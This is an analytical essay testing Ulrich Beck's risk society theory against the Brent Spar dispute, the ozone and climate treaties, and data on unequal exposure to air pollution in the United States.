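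Public attention was also poorly matched to the size of the hazard in 2019, when the British government supported Shell's application to leave the footings of four platforms from the same oilfield in place. According to BMU, the German environment ministry, three of them held around 640,000 cubic metres of oil-contaminated water and 40,000 cubic metres of contaminated sediment in their storage cells. Greenpeace boarded the rigs again, but motorists did not repeat the boycott of 1995. Concrete cells on the seabed are harder to film than activists in inflatable boats dodging water cannon around a platform under tow.

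Rustin's 1994 review, *Incomplete Modernity*, raised a more basic doubt from the left. It argued that lawsuits, media debates and citizens' networks were no match for capital, and might not make up for the decline of parties and trade unions. It also complained that Beck hardly mentions the right to property, on which a firm's power to decide rests. The consumer boycott over Brent Spar did defeat one of the largest companies in the world, but Shell could give way cheaply. It forecast that bringing the platform ashore would cost only about £5 million more than sinking it, and it asked for an exception for the much larger concrete structures. Rustin's doubt is therefore strongest where meeting protesters' demands would be expensive, though the 1998 ban did impose costs on the whole industry.

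### A right to criticise

A boycott comes after a firm has made its plans and a government has approved them. Beck wanted criticism to start earlier, inside the institutions that create the hazards. He regarded independent courts and media as the first safeguards, and he wanted professions to open their decisions to debate. Rustin mentions Beck's idea of a medical parliament that would discuss the ethics of new treatments. Beck also proposed a right to criticism within professions and organisations, which he thought the public should fight for and protect as it does the right to strike.

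Beck argued that often only insiders know enough to recognise a risk or how to avoid it. If an engineer who doubts the official calculation must stay quiet to keep his job, the public has to rely on outsiders with worse information, such as activists who sample the wrong part of a tank. Beck wanted physicists to argue openly with physicists, and doctors with doctors, before a technology left the laboratory, so that lay people could follow the dispute and form a judgement.

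In 1995 the works council of Shell's German company, which represents its employees, protested two days after the occupation began, but the board it protested to had no say in the plan. An engineering firm, Smit, had estimated in a study for Shell that disposal on land would cost a quarter of what Shell claimed. The public heard of it from Greenpeace on 9 June, months after the government had granted the licence. DNV's inventory, which both sides accepted, also came too late for the government's decision, although it cost little compared with any way of getting rid of the platform. Under Beck's proposals, the employees, Smit's engineers and DNV could all have had a hearing before the government decided.

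A formal right to object is not enough, however, since no state replied to Britain's notification during the 60 days. Current whistleblower laws are also narrower than what Beck had in mind. The EU's 2019 directive protects employees who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Shell's plan was lawful, so an engineer who merely thought it unwise would probably have had no protection. Some employees of AI companies have asked for broader protection.

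Employers can reasonably object that a company could hardly function if everyone were free to publish their disagreements, and that insiders make mistakes too. Beck's comparison with strikes suggests an answer, because the right to strike comes with rules. In many countries a union has to hold a ballot or give notice before striking. Employees might similarly have to raise a concern internally and wait for a reply before going public. Beck did not work out such rules, and wrote that nobody could foresee in detail what regulations would be needed.

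## Ozone and climate: does shared danger produce cooperation?

The dispute over Brent Spar led to a regional treaty. Beck expected much wider cooperation against dangers that threaten the whole planet, because no country can escape them or deal with them alone. He used the term "world risk society" for a world in which people everywhere anticipate the same catastrophes. Ozone loss and climate change are a good test of his claim, because both come from gases that spread through the atmosphere whoever releases them, and governments began to negotiate about both within a few years of each other. The ozone layer is now recovering, but the emissions that warm the climate are still rising.

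### The cosmopolitan moment

In his London lecture, Beck uses "transformation" for the alternative to denial and apathy, in which the shock of a global danger leads people to change how they live and govern. He borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that a shock stops people taking the familiar world for granted and so frees them to begin something new. The cosmopolitan moment comes when strangers do this together across borders. Beck gives it six components, which overlap a good deal.

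| Component | What Beck expected | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary enlightenment | A disaster makes people see what they had ignored | Hurricane Katrina put the poverty of black Americans on television |
| Enforced communication | People who would rather ignore each other have to talk | Residents protest against every new power plant |
| Political catharsis | Shared suffering reconciles enemies | Greece and Turkey after two earthquakes in 1999 |
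| Enforced cosmopolitanism | Danger connects people who never chose to be connected | He gives no single case |
| Wake-up call | Citizens want more from the state than free-market doctrine allows | Chernobyl, the Asian financial crisis, 11 September 2001, Katrina |
| Alternative government | States ally with citizens' movements against global capital | He outlines it only as a possibility |

The fourth component depends on a distinction between cosmopolitanism and cosmopolitanization. Cosmopolitanism is an ideal, which Immanuel Kant saw as a task that included a duty to receive strangers hospitably. Cosmopolitanization happens to people whether they approve or not. A Bangladeshi fisherman whose village floods more often because of coal burned in Ohio is connected to the power company's customers, even if he and they have never thought about each other. Beck admits that a forced connection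 loses much of its ethical appeal.

Shared danger connects people, but it is doubtful that this connection makes them cooperate, and Beck's examples of reconciliation are weak evidence that it does. Greek and Turkish ministers had already begun talks before the first earthquake. The tsunami of December 2004 helped bring peace to the Indonesian province of Aceh, as Beck says, but it also struck Sri Lanka, where the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over who should distribute the aid and were at war again in 2006.

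### Emancipatory catastrophism

Beck made the claim bolder in his last years. He had always written about the harmful side effects of good things, such as cheap energy, but in *Emancipatory catastrophism* (Beck, 2015) he wrote about the good side effects of harmful ones. In his account, the prospect of catastrophe violates norms that people hold sacred, which causes an "anthropological shock" that permanently changes how they see the world. The shock then leads to a "social catharsis", in which they connect things they had kept apart. The boldest version, that climate change might save the world, appears in the third chapter of his posthumous 2016 book, according to the BSLS review *Beck, Ulrich, The Metamorphosis of the World*.

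Beck's main case is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Researchers had long known that floods harm some groups more than others, but Beck says that American campaigners had not treated flooding as a question of racial justice. After Katrina they did, and scholars in other countries began to write about floods in the same terms. He insists that this shift is not automatic, because activists, artists and journalists have to work out who the victims are and who is responsible. Goode (2018), in *Emancipatory Catastrophism and the Speculative Imagination*, adds that the shock may at first paralyse people politically.

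The evidence for this case is mostly academic literature, so it shows that scholars changed their vocabulary but gives much less information about whether governments changed their policies. The sociologist Daniel Levy, a colleague of Beck's, also had reservations about the word "emancipatory", and in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism* (2016) he proposes replacing it with "cosmopolitan".

In *How Climate Change Might Save the World*, Beck also adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if he does not. Beck says that even sceptics should act as if climate change were man-made, because the changes this demands are worth making anyway. But replacing power stations and boilers is expensive, so someone who accepts the wager and turns out to be wrong does lose something. Beck wrote that nobody knew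 whether man-made climate change was real, but he also did not need a wager, because the UN's climate panel had concluded in 2013 that human influence was extremely likely to be the main cause of the warming since 1950.

### Ozone

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis about CFCs in June 1974. Manufacturers liked these gases for refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. This atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process with many thousands of other ozone molecules. As the ozone thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

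Beck treats this discovery as part of the climate story and mistakenly describes the warming as a result of the ozone loss. CFCs warm the planet because they trap heat themselves, and the loss of ozone slightly offsets that warming.

Many Americans gave up spray cans before anyone had measured any damage to the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna, promising research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

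Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates did not base the treaty on the ozone hole, because nobody had yet proved what caused it. NASA announced the decisive measurements, from aircraft flown over Antarctica, two weeks after the signing. This makes it hard to read the treaty as an example of Beck's three steps, with the hole as the shock. The hole probably mattered more in 1990, when governments meeting in London replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out.

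The Montreal Protocol made it hard to stay outside by barring members from trading in CFCs with non-members or buying certain products containing CFCs from them. Suppose a country makes a profit of $100 million a year from selling refrigerators containing CFCs evenly across the world, and giving up CFCs would cost it $40 million a year. If members make up 30 per cent of the market, staying out costs the country $30 million in lost profit, so it stays out. If they make up half, staying out costs it $50 million, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the remaining non-members.

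The other part is a fund, agreed in London, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of converting poorer countries' factories. It has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was agreed. Every country in the world eventually ratified the treaty, according to the UN World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

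The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The size of the hole in a single year can mislead about the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, larger than North America, and was the seventh largest in 48 years. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

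The treaty has gaps, though. Chemical companies may still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials, and some of these leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that such leaks and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. Compliance also depends on measurement, because without it nobody would know if the treaty had begun to fail. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

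### Climate

Diplomats tried to repeat this sequence for the climate, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding cuts, agreed at Kyoto in 1997. The Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–12. It required no cuts from China or India and included no trade measures against outsiders. Five months before Kyoto, the American Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada withdrew ten years later, when it was on course to miss its target, and faced no penalty.

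The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced imposed targets with ones that each state sets for itself and has to report on. The shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C, and nearly every state joined. According to the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, two thirds more than in 1990.

The Paris Agreement may still have had some effect. At the time of the Paris conference, projections of warming by 2100 were between 3 and 3.5°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated about 2.8°C under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if all pledges were fulfilled. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of the difference, and it is hard to tell how much the conferences contributed to the fall in their prices.

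On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement for the second time, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 climate convention and the UN's climate panel. His order did not mention the Montreal Protocol, so the United States was leaving the climate treaties while remaining in the ozone treaty.

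### Who gains and who pays

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attribute the difference to interests. A small number of companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes too. Fossil fuels, by contrast, provide about four fifths of the world's energy.

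Sunstein compares official American estimates of the ozone treaty's value with estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's value by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are in billions of dollars but use prices from different years, so comparing benefits with costs within each column is more useful than comparing across columns.

| For the United States | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
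|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if it makes the cuts alone | 1,363 | 0 |
| Cost | 21 | 325 |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on giving up CFCs, even if no other country had followed. It could expect less than four cents back for each dollar spent on Kyoto. The government could therefore support the ozone treaty without any solidarity with people in other countries.

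In the ozone negotiations, the Americans pressed for cuts in CFCs, while the European Community, whose chemical companies exported large quantities of them, resisted. Interests also explain these positions, which are the reverse of what Beck's theory would suggest. He held that Europeans and Americans belong to different "risk cultures", with Europeans worried about the environment and Americans about terrorism.

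But the calculation depends on the danger that Beck wanted to explain. Most of the $3,575 billion comes from preventing illness and death, including more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. An official who doubted Molina and Rowland would have put the benefit near zero. The cheap substitutes also resulted partly from the negotiations. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes how DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when it seemed likely.

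The Kyoto column measures the value of one small treaty, not of stopping climate change, and estimates of the damage from warming have risen since. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024) estimates that one degree of warming lowers world output by about 12 per cent. By their figures, the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if it acted alone. Other economists' estimates are much lower. If Bilal and Känzig are right, the American withdrawals run against the country's interests, and Beck's idea of denial describes them better than a cost-benefit table does.

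Beck could accept much of Barrett's and Sunstein's explanation. He writes that cooperation between enemies is a matter of self-interest, and calls it "cosmopolitan egoism". But his theory doesn't explain why the same governments cooperated on ozone and not on climate, since both dangers threaten everybody. The best case for him is that shared danger led governments to negotiate, and the distribution of costs then decided what they could agree on.

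Beck's other answer was that climate change has already altered people's norms and expectations, "even if it fails at conferences and in politics". This would make his claim almost impossible to refute, and he had himself written that a social theory that cannot be disconfirmed is "worse than false".

### Nationalism and emergency powers

Beck acknowledges that danger can also turn people against each other. In the London lecture he accepts that most people seem to put security before freedom if they have to choose, and that this could produce states that are both authoritarian and "totally ineffective". Elsewhere he calls the uncertainty that risk society leaves with individuals a powerful source of right-wing radicalism. He also saw that some states respond to global danger by becoming more national and paralyse international conferences. He put his hopes in large cities instead. Cities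 have cooperated on climate policy, but they can rarely close a power station outside their boundaries or tax imports.

The Covid-19 pandemic, a danger as global as any Beck described, produced both nationalism and cooperation. By April 2020, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports, mainly of masks, medicines and other medical supplies. Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree without a time limit, though it ended that arrangement in June. But scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks of the outbreak, and governments set up a joint scheme to buy vaccines for poor countries.

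Beck also suggested that climate change might be an "antidote to war" because it gives enemies a reason to treat each other as partners. 

China and the United States, the two largest emitters, have a mixed record of cooperation. China broke off climate talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them about three months later. The two countries have also held talks on the dangers of AI. Their cooperation has continued, but its timing has depended on their rivalry.

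Fear of catastrophe can also favour a technical remedy that needs little agreement. Asayama (2014), in *Catastrophism toward 'opening up' or 'closing down'*, contrasts Beck's hopeful catastrophism with an apocalyptic kind, which encourages the idea of engineering the climate. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spread sulphur particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. One large country could afford to try this alone, and everyone else would have to live with the effects on their rainfall. The particles could also speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. NOAA says that the 2026 ozone assessment will cover these effects.

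### A theory from Munich

Some of Beck's critics thought he was describing the worries of rich countries. In *Revisiting Risk Society*, the historian Stefania Gallini writes that in Bogotá, where she lives, pedestrians may step into an open sewer because someone has stolen the manhole cover to sell the iron. She found it odd to discuss risk society in a quiet part of Munich, one of the safest cities in the world. She objects that modernization outside Europe produced a patchwork, with plantations next to family plots, so she doubts that a cosmopolitan moment would arrive everywhere in the same form. In the same collection, Agnes Kneitz adds that many societies still find the older risks of industrialization more pressing.

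The geographer Heike Egner questions Beck's slogan "cooperate or fail". She doubts that people with different religions and ideologies share an understanding of the problem, and asks who decides what counts as failing. Limiting warming to 2°C may look like success in Germany but like failure on an island that would be under water. Lawrence Culver points out that Bavaria was already planning for changes in its rivers, while Bangladesh has far less money to protect itself. Cheryl Lousley objects to the word "enforced", because it makes cooperation sound inevitable and draws attention away from those who produce the danger.

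Beck said in the London lecture that "catastrophic risk follows the poor", which is also true within countries. He blamed the ozone hole and the greenhouse effect mainly on the industrial West, and warned of a "climate colonialism" in which powerful states impose their solutions on weak ones. But he also argued that complaints about climate injustice show that global risk has created a new standard of justice. This is unconvincing, since poor countries were complaining about unequal treatment long before climate change became a public concern.

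The small island states are Beck's best evidence. They pressed successfully for the Paris Agreement to mention a limit of 1.5°C. Law students in the South Pacific then started a campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, and the government of Vanuatu took it to the UN General Assembly. In July 2025 the court advised unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may owe reparation if they breach it. The campaign is close to what Beck meant by the work of turning a threat into a norm, though the court's opinion is not binding.

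Climate payments have been much slower. Governments agreed in 2022 to set up a fund for countries damaged by climate change, and three years later pledges to it still totaled less than $1 billion. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. The ozone fund has needed only a little over $4 billion in more than thirty years, so rich countries could meet China's and India's demands on ozone without giving up much.

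## Air pollution and class: testing the theory against data

Beck expected shared danger to reduce the differences between social classes as well as between states. "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic," he wrote in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*. This is one of the few claims in the theory that researchers can test directly with data, because they can now estimate people's exposure to air pollution by income and race.

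Beck accepted that hazards often fall on the poor, writing that wealth collects at the top of society and risks at the bottom. Cheap housing stands next to factories, and people with money and education can choose where they live and what they eat. Keller (1996), in *Deset let rizikové společnosti*, a Czech essay on the book's first ten years, reads Beck as describing two competing patterns, one that follows the old class inequalities and one that levels them. Beck thought the levelling pattern would become dominant as hazards grew, because people would lose private ways to avoid them. A family can buy better vegetables, but all classes share the same water supply and air.

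Beck also described a "boomerang effect", by which hazards return to those who produce them or profit from them. German farmers used more than two and a half times as much artificial fertilizer per hectare in 1983 as in 1951, and damaged their own soil. Pesticides that rich countries sold to poor ones came back in cocoa beans and tea leaves. Property could suffer too, since land near a planned power station loses value. Smog stops the polluters' own machines. Beck's readers would have remembered January 1985, when officials in the western Ruhr declared the highest smog alarm, banned most private cars and made factories cut production.

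If smog is democratic, the amount people breathe should hardly depend on their income. If the boomerang effect holds, the people whose spending causes most of the pollution should breathe a similar share of it. If escape routes are closing, the advantage of the rich should shrink over time. Beck had no data to test these predictions, but he saw the need for such data. He mocked a German expert council for reporting that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", remarking that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average.

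### Who breathes what

The best data are on fine particles, called PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. Engines, power stations, factories, stoves and farms emit these particles or the gases that form them. The particles get deep into the lungs and can enter the blood.

To estimate a group's average exposure, researchers multiply the pollutant concentration in each small area by the number of group members who live there, add up the results and divide by the size of the group. If 100 members live in areas with 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air and 300 live in areas with 8, the group's average exposure is 9.

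In *PM2.5 polluters disproportionately and systemically affect people of color*, Tessum, Paolella and colleagues (2021) used an air-quality model to calculate how much PM2.5 each of 5,434 types of source in the official emissions inventory added to the air in the United States in 2014. They calculated this for more than 50,000 grid cells, as small as one kilometre across in cities.

| Group, United States, 2014 | Average exposure (micrograms per cubic metre) | Difference from the whole population |
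|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 6.5 | |
| White | 5.9 | 8 per cent less |
| Hispanic | 7.2 | 11 per cent more |
| Asian | 7.7 | 18 per cent more |
| Black | 7.9 | 21 per cent more |

Income mattered less than race. Tessum and his co-authors divided households into sixteen income bands, from under $10,000 a year to over $200,000, and found that people of colour breathed more than their share of the pollution in every band. The gap between people of colour and white people was about 1.5 micrograms, while the averages for people of colour in different income bands differed by at most about 0.6.

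These are modelled concentrations outside people's homes, but daily travel does not seem to even out the differences. According to *Environmental inequality in the neighborhood networks of urban mobility in US cities*, people from poor and minority neighbourhoods also travel to more polluted places for work, errands and leisure than people from white and better-off ones.

The trend over time is harder to interpret because it depends on how one measures the gap. In *Disparities in PM2.5 air pollution in the United States*, Colmer, Hardman and colleagues (2020) used other researchers' estimates of fine particles, derived from satellite data, ground stations and models, for 8.6 million places in every year from 1981 to 2016. Average pollution fell by 70 per cent. The most polluted tenth of neighbourhoods averaged 34 micrograms in 1981, according to PBS's *Air pollution down in the U.S. but still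 hurts marginalized communities most*. Colmer and colleagues estimated that the difference between neighbourhoods at the 90th and 10th percentiles of pollution fell from 15.7 micrograms in 1981 to 4.2 in 2016.

That gap shrank by almost the same proportion as pollution did, and the dirtiest places in 1981 were mostly still the dirtiest in 2016. Poorer and more Hispanic neighbourhoods tended to become more polluted relative to others, according to Public Health Post's *Air Pollution and the Public's Health*. Colmer and his co-authors conclude that policy reduced pollution but not unfairness, because fairness depends on how places compare.

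For people's health, though, the number of micrograms matters more than the ranking. In one large American study, an extra 10 micrograms was associated with about 15 per cent more deaths from cardiovascular disease. At that rate, the dirtier of the two neighbourhoods would have had about 24 per cent more of these deaths than the cleaner one in 1981 and about 6 per cent more in 2016. By either measure, this doesn't fit Beck's account well. He expected growing hazards to make people more equal, but Americans' exposure became more equal in absolute terms because the hazard shrank.

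*Income, Wealth, and Environmental Inequality in the United States* (Colmer, Qin and colleagues, 2024) linked tax returns from 1979 to 2016 with pollution levels. In 1979, income and pollution were almost unrelated across the country, among both Black and white people. Judged by income alone, smog was then fairly democratic, to use Beck's word, but at every level of income Black people lived with dirtier air than white people. The national figure for income may also hide differences within cities, as in Beck's example of the apples, because many high earners lived in large, dirty cities. By 2016 higher earners had cleaner air, although Beck had expected the advantage of income to fade over these decades. This difference between higher and lower earners grew mainly among Black Americans, because of changes in where richer and poorer Black people lived.

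Differences in income explained only about 10 per cent of the gap in exposure to air pollution between Black and white people in 2016. Tessum and his co-authors attribute part of the rest to housing policy. In the 1930s a federal agency graded city neighbourhoods from A ("best") to D ("hazardous") for mortgage lending, and many Black families could buy or rent only in the lowest grades. The American data therefore support Beck's statement that "risk positions" are not class positions. He thought hazards would cut across class because they spread to everyone, but in the United States they do so partly because they follow race.

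The newest large study, *PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state* (Bekbulat, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), confirms this. It traced fine particles from eleven sectors in each state from 2002 to 2019. In the median state, Black residents breathed about 12 per cent more industrial pollution than the state's average in both 2002 and 2019, and low-income residents about half a per cent more. In micrograms, the gaps narrowed for vehicles and power stations, barely changed for agriculture and generally grew for heating and cooking. In New York, cooking was the largest cause of unequal exposure in 2019. The air-quality model has known weaknesses, and Bekbulat and colleagues recommend checking surprising results such as the New York one against local data.

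Other researchers give income more weight. Harvard's *Race Still a Factor in Air Pollution Exposure* describes a 2022 study covering 17 years that found stark differences between income groups as well as between racial groups.

Some kinds of smog are more democratic than others, probably in large part because they travel farther. Fine particles can drift for hundreds of kilometres, but nitrogen dioxide from traffic thins out within a few hundred metres of the road. *A hyperlocal hybrid data fusion near-road PM2.5 and NO2 annual risk* estimates that American minorities breathe 11 per cent more fine particles than white people but 39 per cent more nitrogen dioxide. Coal-fired power stations, whose tall chimneys spread their smoke widely, are among the few sources that expose white people to more pollution than the average person. Beck was writing when forests dying far from any factory were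 in the news, so he may have generalised from the kinds of pollution that travel farthest. Wildfire smoke also travels far and is becoming more common, but according to *Race disparities in total PM2.5 and wildfire-specific PM2.5 exposure*, few researchers have examined which groups breathe the most of it.

### The boomerang

Two studies help test whether pollution returns to the people who cause it. Gordon Mitchell and Danny Dorling (2003) compared nitrogen dioxide levels in more than ten thousand British communities with the vehicles residents owned. Communities with the fewest cars tended to have the dirtiest air, and those with the most had the cleanest. In the United States, a 2019 study led by Tessum estimated how much fine-particle pollution each racial and ethnic group's spending causes, including the pollution from making and delivering what it buys. White people breathed about 17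 per cent less than they caused. Black people breathed 56 per cent more than they caused, and Hispanic people 63 per cent more.

White Americans still breathe most of the pollution their spending causes, so Beck's boomerang effect partly holds. But because this pollution harms others more than the people who cause it, those people have a weak reason to stop.

Beck's point about property helps to explain this. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone (2005) studied American counties that the Clean Air Act had forced to clean up in the 1970s, and estimated that house prices rose by 0.2 to 0.35 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in particles. Beck was right that pollution takes value away from owners. But once dirty air makes houses cheap, poorer people move in and richer people move out. The fall in property values, which Beck counted as part of the levelling, therefore also sorts people by class.

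Anjum Hajat and colleagues reviewed studies from around the world in 2015. Most of the North American studies found dirtier air in poorer areas, but European results were mixed. In some European cities, wealthy people pay a lot to live in a busy centre. Beck was generalising from West Germany, where his slogan may have been closer to the truth than it was in Britain or the United States.

### Curran's repair

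The sociologist Dean Curran proposed in the *British Journal of Sociology* in 2013 that Beck's theory could explain why class matters more in a risk society. He argued that Beck dismissed class because he was thinking of total catastrophes, such as nuclear war, which would kill rich and poor alike. But most hazards do varying degrees of damage that people can partly foresee, so those with money can avoid some of it.

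Suppose a wealthy family can halve the pollution it breathes by buying air filters and living upwind, while a poor family can do nothing. When outdoor air contains 10 micrograms of pollution per cubic meter, the wealthy family breathes 5 and the poor family breathes 10. If pollution rises to 40, they breathe 20 and 40, so the gap grows from 5 micrograms to 20 although neither family's income has changed. The advantage of being wealthy grows as the air gets worse, until pollution reaches a level that no filter can handle.

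In Beijing in the 2010s, richer people could buy some protection from polluted air. One international school put its sports grounds under domes with filtered air. Using Chinese online sales data, Cong Sun, Matthew Kahn and Siqi Zheng (2017) found that people bought more masks and air filters when the authorities announced heavy pollution, and that richer people were more likely to buy the filters, which are expensive.

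Curran's version keeps Beck's premise that industry produces more and more hazards, and it fits the evidence better. It also explains passages in Beck that look like concessions. Beck wrote of a "systematic attraction" between extreme poverty and extreme risk, and described the Brazilian slum of Villa Parisi, where acid rain ate through the roofs and supermarkets sold gas masks. Curran's theory predicts such places, whereas Beck had to treat them as an overlap between the old society and the new. Curran's theory does not fully explain the American data, because race predicts exposure in the United States much better than income does. He accepts that race and gender also influence who bears the hazards, but his argument is based on wealth.

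Beck replied in the same issue that class was "too soft a category". He objected that Curran considered only the risks to individuals and left out systemic risk, which threatens the institutions everyone depends on. This is a fair point about a collapse of the banks or a nuclear war, but a poor defence of the slogan about smog, because smog harms individuals through the air they breathe.

By then Beck's own position had shifted. In his 2006 London lecture, he presented exposure to risk as replacing class as the main inequality of modern society, which makes risk a source of inequality instead of a remedy for it. He distinguished the probability of a catastrophe from people's vulnerability to it, and expected climate change to do the most damage where poverty, disease and bad government already overlap. In a 2010 essay he called climate change both hierarchical and democratic, because it widens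 the gap between rich and poor but eventually even the richest cannot escape it.

Each half can be true at a different degree of warming, and Curran's argument suggests that the change would come at the point where protection stops working. Beck did not say where this point lies, so his later position is compatible with nearly any distribution of harm, since one can attribute inequality to the hierarchical side of risk and equality to the democratic side.

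### Safer than ever

Many critics object that people in rich countries have never been safer. Global life expectancy was about 64 years when *Risk Society* came out and is now about 73. The World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 deaths a year from storms, floods, droughts and heat in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s, although the world's population had nearly doubled. In the London lecture Beck imagined an outside observer who might conclude that Europeans were worrying about "luxury risks".

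Beck answered that the expectation of disaster compels people to act however safe they are. This answer is not enough, because he had also claimed that industrial societies produce hazards their institutions cannot control. The American data on fine particles contradict that claim for at least one important hazard. Since 1970, regulators have greatly reduced fine-particle pollution with emission limits, filters and permits, the kind of instruments that Beck thought inadequate. Bekbulat and her co-authors still attribute about 65,000 early deaths a year in the United States to fine particles.

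Beck could have given a better answer. Death statistics cover only past events, so they are a poor guide to very large, very rare disasters. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a war or an engineered epidemic that would kill 100 million people. That averages 500,000 deaths a year, nearly half as many as road accidents cause. But the chance of getting through forty years without such a disaster is about 82 per cent. Someone who looked only at deaths since 1986 would probably see steady progress and miss the danger. This answer depends on how likely such disasters are, and therefore on the kind of estimate that Beck distrusted.

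### Could anything refute it?

If Beck means only that people anticipate catastrophe, statistics on actual harm cannot refute him. Researchers can still ask people what they anticipate and observe what governments do about it, but Beck allowed for so many reactions that either a frightened public or a calm one would fit his theory. In 1986 he wrote that the cry "I am afraid!" would hold the risk society together, as "I am hungry!" had done for class society. He also wrote that people who see no escape from a danger stop wanting to think about it, so that society swings between hysteria and indifference. In 2006 he listed denial and apathy among the possible reactions to global risk.

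The theory makes stronger claims about institutions. If a society is increasingly occupied with the hazards it has made, its government should take more or less all of them more seriously over time. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, compared how Britain regulated nine hazards, including pesticide residues, benzene, radon gas, dangerous dogs and local roads. The strictness of the rules and the amount the state spent differed greatly, even between similar hazards. A general change of epoch cannot explain these differences. Lobbying, public opinion and the habits of particular departments explained more.

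### Are people afraid?

For *Risk and Everyday Life* (2003), Deborah Lupton and John Tulloch conducted long interviews in Australia and Britain, 74 of them with Australians, about what the word "risk" meant to people and which risks affected them. Much of what they heard fits Beck's theory. Interviewees thought about risk a good deal, and many were sceptical of governments and experts. But they talked mostly about money, work, crime, health, driving and relationships, and less about invisible threats to the planet. Their fears varied with age, sex, occupation, sexuality and where they lived. Former car workers in an English city that had lost its factories, for example, had different worries from migrants.

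Many also liked risk. They described climbing, travelling or leaving a safe job as ways to learn something about themselves, and one said life would be "pretty dull" without it. Beck had mentioned the older meaning of risk, which suggested bravery and adventure, but thought it no longer applied to modern hazards. Giddens's view that risk can also be attractive describes these people better. The sample was small and not chosen to represent either country, so it can show that some people think in ways Beck overlooked, but not how many.

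In *Ulrich Beck: A Critical Introduction to the Risk Society* (2004), the British sociologist Gabe Mythen argues more broadly that Beck treated the most extreme hazards, such as nuclear accidents, as the model for all hazards, and assumed with little evidence that the public shared his alarm. Mythen also thinks the new hazards have mostly reinforced old inequalities. The air pollution data support him, and the interviews partly support him too. However, people may keep their doubts to themselves, as Wynne found in Cumbria, and cultural theory would expect different groups to fear different things anyway.

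Surveys reach many more people but use shorter questions. In 2023 Gallup interviewed about 147,000 people in 142 countries for the World Risk Poll, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Gallup asked them to name, in their own words, the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. Road accidents came first, followed by crime and violence, and far fewer people named climate change or severe weather. Yet in the previous poll, in 2021, about two thirds had agreed that climate change threatened people in their country within the next twenty years. People seem able to believe that a global danger is real without fearing it in their daily lives.

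Cars are also a manufactured hazard, but an ordinary one that insurers have priced for a century. The poll suggests that people have not got used to road deaths. Beck lists these deaths among the examples that defenders of nuclear power use to belittle its dangers. They say that Germany loses the equivalent of a medium-sized town on the roads every year and that people have got used to it.

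## Insurers and artificial intelligence

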